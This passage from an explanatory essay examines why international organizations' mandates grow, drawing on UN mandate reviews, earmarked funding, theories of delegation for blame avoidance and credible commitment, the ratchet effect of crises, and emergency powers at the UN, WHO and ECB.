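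The example assumes that a government can add a task without the others' consent. If the three governments voted on each task separately, the two that got nothing from it would vote no. They would need some reason to agree, such as a trade of favors or a habit of letting each other's projects through. The UN adopts many resolutions without a vote, which gives governments ample opportunity for both.

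The closest evidence from the UN concerns tasks assigned without extra money. In 2024, more than 15 percent of General Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", a practice over four times as common as in 2000. No government's contribution rises as a result. Staff instead give up other work, including work that other governments value, so capping the budget doesn't remove the temptation to add tasks.

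This fits the example but doesn't test it, because the figures don't show what each task is worth to each government. Contributions are also very unequal, and small, poor countries pay almost nothing toward a new task. The Solomon Islands, speaking for the Pacific island states, still welcomed the Assembly's 2026 vote to restrain new mandates, although low contributions should make such countries the keenest to add tasks. Its delegate said that every extra report and negotiation weighs on a small delegation, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). New tasks take diplomats' time as well as money, and small countries have the least time to spare.

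### What the UN found when it counted its mandates

Most of the UN's figures come from the Secretary-General's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*, first published in July 2025. Its best-known figure, more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946, counts everything the main bodies have adopted, including texts that later ones replaced. UN bodies cite nearly 4,000 texts for their current budgets, which the review calls active mandates. The finding that more than 85 percent have no provision for review or termination applies only to these active mandates.

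The number of resolutions passed each year rose sharply in the General Assembly in the 1980s and in the Security Council in the 1990s, and has mostly leveled off since. Over 30 percent of the subjects of Assembly resolutions in 1990 were still subjects in 2024. Since 2010, more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been very or extremely similar to earlier versions. Mandates therefore accumulate partly because governments renew old work, which is a different problem from expansion.

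Resolutions of the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council averaged more than 3,000 words in 2024, nearly triple the average 30 years earlier. Longer resolutions may assign more tasks, but they may also just have longer preambles, so word count is a rough measure of a mandate's scope.

Mandates also commonly overlap. In a typical year since 1990, about 20 subjects of Assembly resolutions also came up in resolutions of the Economic and Social Council or the Human Rights Council. About half of the development mandates in the programme budget, and about a third of those on peace and security, are cited by more than one UN body. Around 50 citations refer to mandates that appear inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, whose deadline was 2015. The United Nations points out that overlap can be useful if governments intend it, but governments often can't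 see what other bodies have already ordered.

In 2024 the UN facilitated 27,000 meetings, and its Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports. Direct costs such as editing and translation came to over $360 million, more than 10 percent of the regular budget, excluding staff time spent on research and writing. Nearly 65 percent of the reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads. But governments also use reports to monitor the staff, so some of this apparent growth in the UN's work results from governments' efforts to control it.

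### What the 2026 resolution commits governments to

Governments have tried to reduce the number of UN mandates since 1954. The last big attempt began in 2006 and examined them one by one, which proved unmanageable. The General Assembly's resolution of March 31, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), deals mainly with procedure. Only Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia voted against it.

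Under the resolution, a government that proposes a new mandate must supply a short concept note setting out the purpose, the likely cost, existing mandates on the subject and who would do the work. This should reduce accidental duplication, but it is less clear that it would reduce deliberate expansion. The three governments in the shared-cost example know exactly what every task costs and still add them all, so a cost estimate helps only if other governments are willing to object.

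Governments also agreed to put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate, ideally with a review every three to five years, and to order only the meetings and reports that a mandate needs. They were more cautious about ending mandates. New ones should include a retirement clause only "as appropriate", and an existing one stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out, it expires under its own terms or governments decide to change it. A mandate therefore continues if its review ends in disagreement. The planned reviews of existing mandates exclude those in the Charter, those that set universal norms or create institutions, and those on continuing political situations that affect peace and security, unless governments agree otherwise.

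If governments can't agree on whether to continue a program, an expiry date means it ends by default instead of continuing. The Security Council must usually renew peacekeeping missions periodically, and any of its five permanent members can veto a renewal. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* discusses the UN mission in Western Sahara, which a veto ended after 35 years. If the mission's mandate had been open-ended, a veto would have protected it from closure. Governments therefore have a reason to avoid expiry clauses for programs they favor, even if they would like other governments' programs to expire.

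The resolution has so far produced mostly guidance. On May 29 the working group that governments set up to carry it out issued templates for concept notes and model clauses for review and retirement. On September 3 its co-chairs, Brattested and Wallace, told the Assembly (*GA*, 2026) that the proposed criteria for ending mandates were not binding and that volunteer groups of governments would test them in pilot reviews. They reported no retirements. The Secretary-General's list of inactive, duplicate and completed mandates is not due until the end of December, and the working group has until the end of March 2027 to consider it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Walk the Talk* (2026) called the Assembly's autumn committee season the "first real test" of the promises, because delegates would then be drafting actual mandates.

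### How one donor can steer an organization

A government that can't win a vote for a new task can offer to pay for it with earmarked funding, which is reserved for a topic, project or country the donor has chosen. If managers accept the money, they hire staff and start the work, often without any new instruction from the full membership. When the grant runs out, they still have specialists to keep busy, so they have a reason to look for another grant on the same subject.

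Most of the UN system's funding is now of this kind. In 2023 about 80 percent of the system's funds came from voluntary contributions, and donors earmarked over 85 percent of those, according to the United Nations. Donors had therefore restricted roughly two-thirds of all the money. The Secretariat depends less on voluntary contributions, which make up about 40 percent of its funds.

In 2025, UN insiders and outside experts told governments that earmarking often leads UN bodies to take on work that another body could do better, according to the UN General Assembly's *Interim Report back by the Co-Chairs* (2025). Some leaders also spend too much time raising money.

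In principle, earmarking solves the shared-cost problem. A donor that had to pay the full 3 for a task worth 2 would not fund it. But the problem returns if the grant doesn't cover the full cost. Suppose the donor gives 1.2 and the other 1.8 comes from the shared budget, with each of the three governments paying 0.6. The donor then pays 1.8 in total for something worth 2, and the other two governments pay 0.6 each and get nothing. This risk is greater with small grants, because administration makes up a larger share of their cost. In 2023, more than 60 percent of government grant transactions in the UN system were for under $1 million.

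Governments know that earmarking weakens their joint control. In a 2019 agreement called the funding compact, they promised to put more money into pooled funds, which combine several donors' contributions for a broader purpose. The target was 30 percent of voluntary funding, but in 2023 the share was below 10 percent. In a 2024 survey, nearly 40 percent of governments said they preferred to earmark. Each donor presumably wants the others to give flexibly while it keeps control of its own money.

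An earmark shows what a donor was willing to pay for, but not who had the idea. UN staff also pitch projects to donors, as UNDP's did to the GEF. Researchers have tried to determine statistically whether money leads the work or follows it.

### Do officials write their own instructions?

The Secretariat has an obvious reason to attribute the growth of mandates to governments. The review came from the Secretary-General at a time of budget cuts, and it did not assess whether any particular mandate was worthwhile. It does admit some failings by the Secretariat. For example, the Secretary-General has not often used the existing authority to propose ending particular outputs.

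Eugene Chen, writing as casquebleu in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* (2025), argues that the review has the wrong target. Chen attributes duplication mostly to poor management inside the Secretariat, whose units guard their mandates because they need them to justify their budgets. Old mandates lapse on their own as new decisions replace them, and most existing ones date from the past ten years. A cynical reading is that the review lets the Secretary-General avoid confronting those units by handing the problem to governments.

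The point about management is persuasive, since the Secretary-General often has wide discretion over who carries out a mandate. The point about age is weaker because many recent resolutions largely repeat older ones, so a mandate from last year may authorize work that has been going on for decades.

Officials also help write mandates, although mandates formally belong to governments. Under the 2026 resolution, the Secretariat is to help proposers, on request, with cost estimates and advice on which UN body should lead. Many governments had asked for such help. Nicaragua's delegate complained that the text gave the Secretariat "disproportionate" flexibility in reviewing mandates. Officials can also propose work in a report that governments then endorse, in which case the instructions may appear only in the report and not in the resolution.

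Peacekeeping offers a more direct test, because the Secretariat usually recommends tasks in a public report before the Security Council decides. UN diplomats complain of "Christmas tree" mandates, to which everyone adds something. The mandate of the UN force in Cyprus, a typical Cold War mission, took up one paragraph, while the Central African Republic mission's runs to 14 pages. *Decorating the “Christmas Tree”* (Oksamytna and Lundgren, 2021) compared the recommended and adopted tasks of 19 missions launched between 1998 and 2014.

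The Council accepted 89 percent of the tasks that the Secretariat proposed. It added tasks of its own about as often as it dropped the Secretariat's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials push for growth while governments hold them back. The Council was also more likely to reject proposed tasks that had not appeared in earlier mandates, and preferred to introduce new kinds of tasks itself. Governments therefore seem to have led the expansion into new kinds of work at least as much as officials did.

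The high acceptance rate is harder to interpret. Oksamytna and Lundgren acknowledge that it could reflect real agreement, persuasion by officials, or officials recommending only what they expected the Council to accept. The last would be anticipatory expansion. The permanent members also watch peacekeeping closely and draft most of the resolutions themselves, so officials may have more influence over mandates that powerful governments care less about.

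Even when governments draft a resolution, the idea can come from an official. As Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon began to describe the protection of cultural heritage as a security matter, which encouraged France and Italy to propose Security Council resolutions on it. Anyone counting resolutions by sponsor would credit the idea to the two governments.

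## Delegating to avoid blame or to make promises credible

Governments sometimes give an organization work that they could do themselves. A government may expect the decisions to be unpopular and want someone else to make them, or it may want people to believe a promise that it will later be tempted to break. Both are motives for principal-driven expansion, but a government that wants someone to blame needs a different kind of delegate from one that wants people to believe its promises.

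### Why legislators might prefer an agency to a law

Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, asked when and why the US Congress sets up a regulatory agency instead of writing a law and letting the courts enforce it. Fiorina thought the common answer, that modern problems are complex and legislators are busy, was mostly a rationalization, because politicians find the time to master a complex subject when they have a reason to.

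Legislators may delegate to avoid blame. When they write the rules themselves, they get all the credit from voters who gain and all the blame from voters who lose, but an agency that writes the rules takes some of each. If a rule would bring a legislator 6 units of credit and 8 of blame, the legislator would vote against it. But if an agency takes half of the blame and only a quarter of the credit, the legislator keeps 4.5 units of credit and 4 of blame, and so gains by delegating. The government then regulates something it would otherwise have left alone, so blame avoidance can increase the total amount of public work as well as shift work from legislators to agencies.

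Legislators are most likely to get the credit and the agency the blame when a small, organized group gains and the general public loses. The group knows which legislators to thank, while the public sees only the agency. A rival candidate could tell voters who created the agency, but people who each lose a little have little reason to listen. Fiorina presented such explanations as possibilities that could all be true at once, and did not firmly conclude which mattered most.

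Vaubel extended the argument to international organizations in 1986. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes his description of the IMF as a "bogeyman or scapegoat" for its members. Borrowing governments can escape responsibility for painful measures, and lending governments avoid the resentment they would face for imposing the conditions themselves.

### A laboratory test of blame shifting

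Bartling and Fischbacher used an experiment with students in Zurich to test whether delegation shifts blame. Each group of four had a first player, a second player and two receivers. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 to each of the first two players and 1 to each receiver. The first player could also make the second player choose instead. One receiver, chosen at random, could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, then about $2.40.

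In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerized die. In yet another, the first player could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly. The receivers' average punishments for an unfair result were as follows.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
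| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The first player could only be fair or delegate, and the second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

The first players evidently expected this. Only 17 percent of them delegated when nobody could punish, but 56 percent did when a receiver could. Under the threat of punishment, delegating also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, receivers did not learn to punish delegation more, and first players delegated more often in the later rounds.

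A delegate who could have chosen otherwise took much more of the blame than a die did. But in another experiment, *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, participants blamed principals significantly less when the principals acted through an agent, even though the agent could not change the outcome. A government might therefore escape some blame by pointing to an organization that only carries out its orders.

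### Do voters blame the delegate?

Voters know more than the players in these games, because journalists and opposition parties tell them who set up the organization and who failed to supervise it. *Administrators vs. Politicians* examined how Americans assign responsibility for federal programs such as small business loans and food inspections. Bad results made people less willing to vote for the politicians involved, but less so when people could identify a particular administrator.

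Delegation did not reliably protect ministers in two British exam scandals. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three ways to avoid blame. Agency strategies limit a politician's formal responsibility, for example by delegating. Policy strategies involve removing discretion or choosing the procedure that will attract the least criticism. Presentational strategies use excuses, denials and publicity. The first two must be in place before something goes wrong.

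In Scotland in 2000, about 16,700 exam candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, critics accused exam boards of moving grade boundaries, and a review raised the grades of nearly 2,000 candidates. England had delegated more of the work, so its minister had more people to blame. She dismissed the head of the exam regulator, with no measurable effect on the next day's press criticism, and he then made damaging allegations about ministers' involvement. She eventually resigned, whereas no Scottish minister did. Delegation can fail to protect a minister when the person blamed responds with accusations, though two cases can't show that it never works.

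International organizations may be easier to blame because voters know less about them and can't vote them out. In *Blaming Europe?* (2014), Sara Hobolt and James Tilley found that whether voters held the European Union responsible depended heavily on whether they already liked it, and that national politicians blamed it less often than the scapegoat theory suggests. People who held the EU responsible for bad results had no European government to vote against, so they lost trust in the EU as a whole. A government that often blamed an international organization could therefore damage one it still needed.

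### Governments that want the IMF's conditions

The political scientist James Vreeland argued in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003) that some governments want the Fund's conditions as well as its money, because conditions help them push through reforms they already favor. Suppose a president wants to cut spending, and legislators would lose 3 units of support by accepting the cuts. If they would lose nothing by rejecting the cuts, they will reject them. But if the president first signs an IMF agreement that requires the cuts, rejecting them endangers the loan and may alarm investors. If legislators would then lose 5 units by rejecting the cuts, they will accept them.

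Vreeland's best-known case is Uruguay, which signed an IMF agreement in 1990 even though it had ample foreign reserves. President Luis Alberto Lacalle wanted to reduce the budget deficit but lacked a majority in the legislature. Vreeland also found that workers' share of manufacturing income fell under IMF programs, so a government whose supporters own businesses may have another reason to want one. Uruguay probably didn't sign simply because it needed cash, but a country may also sign an agreement to reassure its foreign creditors.

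In this argument, the president gains leverage even if every voter knows who invited the IMF, because rejection now has worse consequences. Evidence that governments seek conditions therefore doesn't by itself show that they escape blame. But it does make the IMF's own role harder to judge, because a condition that looks like an intrusion by the Fund may have come from the borrower's finance ministry. A government that asked for the condition to avoid blame has good reason not to say so.

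### Why people don't believe a tempting promise

A government that promises low inflation faces a different problem, which economists have studied since the 1970s. Workers and companies agree on wages and prices before they know what inflation will be. If it turns out higher than they expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms, and employment rises for a while. The government's loss can be written as

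½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the value the government puts on each unit of surprise. Suppose that b = 4.

Once people have set their wages, the government can no longer change πᵉ. One more unit of inflation then adds about π through the first term and subtracts 4 through the second, so the government does best to raise inflation until π = 4, whatever people expected.

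| Inflation people expect | Government's loss if it chooses 0 | Government's loss if it chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |

In both rows the government is better off by 8 if it chooses inflation of 4. (A negative loss is a gain.) People who understand this will expect 4, so there is no surprise and no extra employment, and the government ends up with a loss of 8. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be zero. The government may be sincere when it promises zero inflation, but people doubt the promise because they can see what the government will want to do later.

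The government can reduce its loss by handing the decision to a central banker who values surprise inflation less than it does. A banker with the government's b of 4 would choose inflation of 4 and change nothing. One with a b of 2 would choose 2, people would expect 2, and the government's loss would fall from 8 to 2. One with a b of 0 would bring the loss to zero. Gilardi (2007) points out in *Same, But Different* that this breaks the "ally principle", the usual advice to delegate to people who share one's aims.

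But the government could still overrule the banker after people have set their wages. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation therefore only moves the problem. In this example, the government gains 8 by overruling a banker who has chosen zero inflation, so the promise is believable only if the penalty for overruling is greater than 8. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, shows that McCallum's objection holds if the best policy is fixed in advance and governments can protect a policy as firmly as they can protect a delegate. But delegation improves credibility when governments also need flexibility, because a central banker can respond to an oil shock in ways that a law requiring zero inflation wouldn't allow.

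### Agents and trustees

Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, distinguishes an agent, whose job is to save the principal time and effort, from a trustee, who is there to make the principal's commitments believable. A good agent does what the principal would have done, but a trustee who did the same would make the commitments no more believable, because people already know that the principal will be tempted to break them. The idea comes from private law, where parents who put money in a trust for their children can't simply take it back when they want a new car, because the trustee has to refuse.

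Majone's argument can also support creating more bodies. Majone (2000) warned that the European Commission was becoming more political and more dependent on the European Parliament, which made it harder to keep long-term commitments. He proposed delegating much more power to independent European agencies.

Alter's *Agents or Trustees?* applies the distinction to international courts. Governments choose trustees for their personal reputation or professional norms and give them authority to use their own judgment. An earlier version of the paper adds that trustees act on behalf of a beneficiary. A human rights court, for example, protects individuals, often from the governments that created it. Alter argues that governments find it harder to threaten trustees with new terms or the loss of their posts, and that such threats work less well. A judge whose reputation depends on impartiality may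 suffer more from giving in than from losing the job.

Governments don't always respect this independence. Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, studied 15 years of appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body and found that the process was highly political. After controversial rulings, governments paid more attention to candidates' opinions and opposed those they considered too activist. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found that, in general, governments attached more legal constraints to powers delegated for credibility than to those delegated for efficiency. This fits poorly with Majone's theory, although a constraint can also make a promise more credible. For instance, requiring a central bank to explain its decisions makes it harder for ministers to influence the bank quietly.

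### What each motive predicts

The two motives would lead a government to different choices, at least in their pure forms.

| | To avoid blame | To make a promise credible |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it hands over | Unpopular decisions | Decisions that future politicians will be tempted to distort |
| Delegate it prefers | A visible outsider who privately wants much the same thing | Someone known to resist what the government will later want |
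| Discretion it grants | Enough to make the delegate look responsible, with informal influence kept | Real freedom to decide, usually toward a narrow goal |
| Response to failure | Criticize, dismiss or reorganize the delegate | Tolerate mistakes, since punishment makes the promise less believable |

Machiavelli's account of Cesare Borgia is an extreme example of delegating to avoid blame. According to LSE's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021), Borgia left cruel measures to his Spanish minister in 1502. The minister's later execution apparently pleased the public. Governments can also delegate to make their promises credible. A government that had appointed a central banker to keep inflation low would defeat its purpose if it dismissed the banker for raising interest rates before an election.

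The same institution can deflect blame and make promises credible, so it is hard to tell why a government delegated to it. An independent central bank makes a promise of low inflation more credible, and it also takes the blame for expensive mortgages. Public criticism from ministers doesn't settle the question, because a government might criticize the bank to escape blame or because it really wants looser policy. Secret pressure on the bank would be better evidence that the government wasn't seeking credibility, although a later government may regret a promise that an earlier one meant.

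### How protecting a promise can let a trustee grow

A government that wants credibility has to make it hard to correct the organization it delegates to, even though most tools for controlling an organization are meant to make correction easy. The government can't easily limit this protection to the decisions it had in mind.

Suppose that repealing a central bank's law would let the government set inflation itself and cancel any work the bank had added. As in the earlier example, the government loses 1 from each unit of unwanted work. With b = 4, the government would gain 8 from setting inflation itself, plus 1 for each unit of added work it cancelled. If repeal also brought a loss of 13, the bank could add up to 5 units before the government had a reason to repeal the law.

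The founders might have wanted the cost to be 13 because temptation varies. Before a difficult election, b might rise to 5, and the gain from breaking the promise would then be 12.5. A cost of 9 would protect the bank only in an ordinary year. A cost high enough for the worst year leaves the bank room to expand in the others. But if the bank uses all 5 units of that room, repeal would be worth 17.5 in the difficult year, and the government could abolish both the added work and the bank's independence. A cautious trustee would therefore expand less than it could, and it may not want to expand at all.

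Alter (2008) describes a similar development in courts. Governments often delegate to a court to bind others, and less often to bind themselves. Occasionally a court uses authority meant to bind others to bind the governments themselves. In the 1950s, for example, governments gave the European Court of Justice the job of keeping the new European institutions within their powers, among other tasks. In 1963 the court ruled that a Dutch company could use the founding treaty against the Dutch government in a Dutch court, despite objections from the Dutch and Belgian governments. In 1964 it ruled that European law overrides conflicting national law. Amending the treaty to reverse either ruling would have required every member government to agree.

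Alter considers such transformations rare, and the treaty's text gave the judges some support. But if the test is whether governments would have ordered the change beforehand, this one was agent-driven, even though governments had created the independence that made it possible. Their later compliance would be misleading evidence on this question, because they had deliberately made it hard not to comply.

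## Do powers gained in a crisis stay?

Governments often give an organization extra powers in an emergency, and sometimes the organization takes them without asking. If the powers outlast the emergency, the mandate has grown, perhaps without anyone intending it. Economists first studied this pattern in national governments, whose spending they could follow through wars and depressions.

### Why spending stays high after a war

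British government spending rose sharply in both world wars and fell after each one, but never to its prewar level. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, explained this by what taxpayers will tolerate. In quiet times people have a fairly stable idea of a reasonable tax burden, which holds spending down even when many of them would like more public services. In a war they accept taxes they would once have refused, and they keep accepting them afterward. The government can then pay for things it already wanted to do. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. They wrote that the British budget of 1950 would have been unthinkable before the war, but that no one seriously argued for going back.

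Wars also create lasting obligations, such as veterans' pensions, and the state may take over charities' services that it can't easily hand back.

*Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) shows a similar pattern in American figures. Federal tax revenue rose from 9.8 percent of GDP in 1941 to 17.3 percent in 1943, and was still 14.7 percent in 1946. Transfers to households rose from 1.1 percent of GDP in 1944 to 5.4 percent in 1946, partly because of new benefits for veterans. By 1953 transfers had fallen to 3.4 percent, while tax revenue was 16.2 percent. The Korean War came in between, so the 1953 tax level isn't due only to the Second World War.

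### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs extended the idea from spending to power in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. He divided each episode into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a peak, retrenchment, and normal growth again from a higher starting point. Retrenchment reverses only part of the expansion. For this to be a ratchet effect, government must also stay larger for a long time than it would have been if its earlier growth had continued. Otherwise the crisis only brought forward growth that was coming anyway.

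Higgs cared most about the range of decisions a government controls. A government that needs more soldiers can hire them at market wages, which makes an existing function more expensive. If it drafts them instead, it gains a new power over people's lives. Higgs argued that governments at war favor the draft because voters notice taxes, while much of what a conscript loses never appears in a budget.

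The people who benefit and the officials who run the programs can then help hold the new level in place. New York City's rent controls date from World War II, as Higgs notes in an article for Econlib, and tenants who pay less because of them have a reason to defend them. Officials usually know more about their programs than the legislators who might close them. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes the historian Godfrey Hodgson, who wrote that wartime service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power", which they kept when they went back to their law offices and classrooms.

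Legal precedent can preserve a power that nobody is using. In 1917 Congress authorized the president to control dealings in gold and foreign exchange. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used the same law to close the banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard. Government spending figures from the 1920s would not have shown that this power existed.

Higgs put the most weight on changed beliefs. Americans who had lived under wartime economic controls had also seen elections held on schedule and churches stay open, so warnings about where such controls would lead became less convincing. But beliefs are hard to measure. Higgs conceded that ideology tends to show up in statistical work as a residual, the part that the measured causes fail to explain, and a residual can contain many other things.

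### How much did the crisis leave behind?

Suppose an organization has 10 tasks before a crisis, 18 at the peak and 13 afterward. If it was already growing and would have had 12 tasks by then anyway, the crisis left only 1 extra task, even though the total rose by 3.

| Tasks the organization would have had without the crisis | Tasks the crisis left behind |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 |
| 13 | 0 |
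| 14 | −1 |

No one can observe how much government would have grown without a crisis. Peacock and Wiseman found that if British government spending had kept growing as fast as it did just before World War I, its share of the economy in 1955 would have been about the same as it actually was. But Higgs suggested that peacetime growth might have stopped without crises to break down resistance to it. In that case, subtracting the peacetime trend would remove part of the crises' effect.

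Counting tasks also treats them as equal, so an organization that gives up three minor tasks after a crisis but keeps one sweeping emergency power would appear to have shrunk.

### What the statistical tests found

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that most growth in government would probably have happened without war. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. In 1980 its government spent 60 percent of GDP, compared with 43 percent in Britain. Sweden's example shows that a government can grow large without a war, but it doesn't rule out that wars have lasting effects on government.

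Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, compared the same two countries, Britain and Sweden, using data from the early 19th century onward. British spending clearly rose to a higher level after World War I. It appears to have done so again after World War II only if one ignores the rising trend. Swedish spending also did not return to its old level after World War I, so neutrality did not spare Sweden the crisis. But Sweden's spending share fell after peaking during economic crises in 1982 and 1993. Durevall and Henrekson concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government spending.

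Results for the United States are also mixed. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, found four apparent ratchets since 1800: the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. After corrections for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's spending to resemble the previous year's, only World War I and the Depression stood out clearly. Granese and colleagues did find a ratchet after World War II, in which cuts in defense spending led to lasting increases in transfers, but it depended on the economy doing well.

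Some economists look for a smaller ratchet in ordinary recessions. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (*Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, 2004) found that in OECD countries between 1975 and 1998, government spending rose as a share of GDP in recessions and only partly fell back in expansions. They estimated the long-run effect at about 2 percent of GDP. Durevall and Henrekson also found an imbalance in postwar Britain, but it came from rapid spending growth in good years, which is not what the theory predicts.

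Higgs replied to such tests that economists had mistaken a theory about scope and power for one about spending. The best support for this reply comes from O'Reilly and Powell's *War and the growth of government* (2015), which examined wars between 1965 and 2010 and found that they permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This result is the most relevant to mandates. But if the ratchet concerns things that are hard to count, it is also harder to refute. Many newer applications are case studies by sympathetic scholars, such as those Hall and Yonk introduce in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (2025) for the institute where Higgs is a senior fellow. In one, the United States and China each treat the other's expansion as a new crisis, which gives neither much chance to retreat.

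### Emergency powers in international organizations

Most theories of mission creep describe small steps that governments hardly notice, but Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that a crisis can produce an "authority leap", in which an organization openly exceeds its normal limits and justifies this as necessary. It takes on functions that belong to other bodies and overrides rights that governments or individuals normally have.

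Kreuder-Sonnen gives two main reasons to expect powers gained in a crisis to last. First, an organization is unlikely to take them against the wishes of its most powerful members, who can later block their repeal. Second, international law has few courts that can strike a power down, and practice that governments accept can change what the law permits. The study's cases show that organizations do gain powers suddenly and can keep them, but not how often this happens, as Kreuder-Sonnen acknowledges, because the cases were chosen for variety.

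Less than three weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to change their laws on terrorist financing. Its order included rules from a treaty that most states had not yet ratified. Until then, the Council had mainly responded to particular conflicts and had not written general laws. The United States did most of the drafting. "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" Colombia's deputy ambassador later asked. When the Council legislated again in 2004, on weapons of mass destruction, countries including Brazil, India and Pakistan objected, but the permanent members made only minor concessions. The Council passed further general laws in 2014 and 2017.

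By contrast, the Council accepted limits on its blacklist of terrorism suspects, which imposed severe sanctions on individuals and gave them no access to a court. It did so after years of protest and, from 2008 onward, rulings by the European Union's Court of Justice.

Most of the permanent members had wanted to keep both powers, so their strength alone can't explain why only one survived intact. In E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen's *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, a summary of a book on the subject, attributes the difference to which side had the more convincing arguments. An emergency power is more likely to last if people still see the threat as serious, if the measures seem to work, and if they don't violate widely accepted rights. The legislation affected the rights of states when fear of terrorism was high, whereas the blacklist denied people a fair hearing,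 and the main fight over it came after that fear had faded.

This explanation risks becoming circular if we decide which arguments were convincing by looking at who won. But we can judge public fear, visible results and harm to individuals separately from the outcome, and the WHO is a case where we can try this.

### The WHO after SARS and after swine flu

SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774. The WHO's secretariat issued the travel warnings described earlier even though the 1969 rules barred it from even publishing information about an outbreak without the affected government's approval. Kreuder-Sonnen found no sign that any government had helped to plan or authorize the warnings. China and Canada bore most of the losses, while other powerful countries gained protection and lost nothing.

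The outbreak ended within months, and most governments regarded the WHO's response as a success. Its staff had long requested wider powers and could now cite SARS in support. In 2005 governments approved, some grudgingly, new International Health Regulations that let the director-general declare an international health emergency and recommend measures against it, after consulting a committee of experts. The staff had proposed this power and pressed to keep it, but governments made it permanent.

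The 2009 swine flu pandemic was the first big test of the new rules. The virus proved milder than many governments had feared. Critics asked whether experts with ties to drug companies had influenced the WHO, which did not name the members of its emergency committee until the pandemic was over. Director-General Margaret Chan defended the organization's decisions, but the backlash led to several restrictions on its authority, according to E-International Relations. The arguments that had helped the WHO after SARS were much weaker, since the threat looked smaller and the benefits were harder to see.

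Governments left the core of the 2005 rules in place, and the WHO declared another emergency over the Zika virus in 2016. In *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn that emergency powers can make it easier to treat later health problems as security threats too. The WHO has not followed this pattern consistently, and critics complained that it did too little in the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

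Covid-19 led to both more authority for the WHO and more explicit limits on it. Amended regulations, which took effect in September 2025, let the director-general declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert. The pandemic agreement that governments adopted in May 2025 states that it gives the secretariat no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. The United States rejected the amended regulations and left the WHO in January 2026. Its departure left the WHO's formal emergency powers in place but took away a major source of the money needed to use them.

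### The European Central Bank in the euro crisis

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, mainly to keep prices stable. The EU's treaties forbid it to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. In 2010, when investors feared that Greece and others would default, the ECB began buying government bonds from investors. In 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The bank then announced that it could buy the bonds of countries that accepted strict conditions, which in effect made it a lender of last resort to governments.

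Germany's central bank opposed the purchases, which many observers took as a sign that the ECB had defied its most powerful member. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that this confuses the German central bank with the German government, which was reluctant at first but came to support the policy. Most other eurozone governments quietly supported it too. The ECB was therefore doing what governments wanted but preferred not to do themselves. This comes close to anticipatory expansion, with some blame avoidance by the governments.

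The ECB acquired one new power mostly on its own initiative, but in the same crisis creditor governments, led by Germany, instructed it to take on another. Together with the European Commission and the IMF, it formed the "Troika", which negotiated the conditions of rescue loans and checked that borrowers met them. The conditions covered wages, health care and labor law, subjects that the treaties largely leave to national governments. The creditor governments used the three institutions to impose the terms they wanted.

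EU institutions and the creditor governments defended the new arrangements, while opponents wanted different things. Right-wing parties in creditor countries disliked the loans, and left-wing parties in borrowing countries disliked the conditions. In 2011 governments agreed to amend the treaties to allow a permanent rescue fund with strict conditions. An Irish member of parliament challenged the fund, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2012.

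The Troika's power over Greece has since weakened, while the ECB's power to buy bonds has grown. Kreuder-Sonnen wrote in 2019 that the Troika still held a veto over Greek legislation, but Greece had left its last loan program in August 2018, which removed most of its creditors' leverage. The ECB launched a much larger bond-buying program during the pandemic in 2020, and in 2022 it created another that can support a country without a rescue loan. Its holdings from the pandemic program have shrunk since it stopped replacing maturing bonds at the end of 2024, but the programs of 2012 and 2022 have no expiry date, and the bank has kept the power to buy again.

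### Is a crisis a third explanation?

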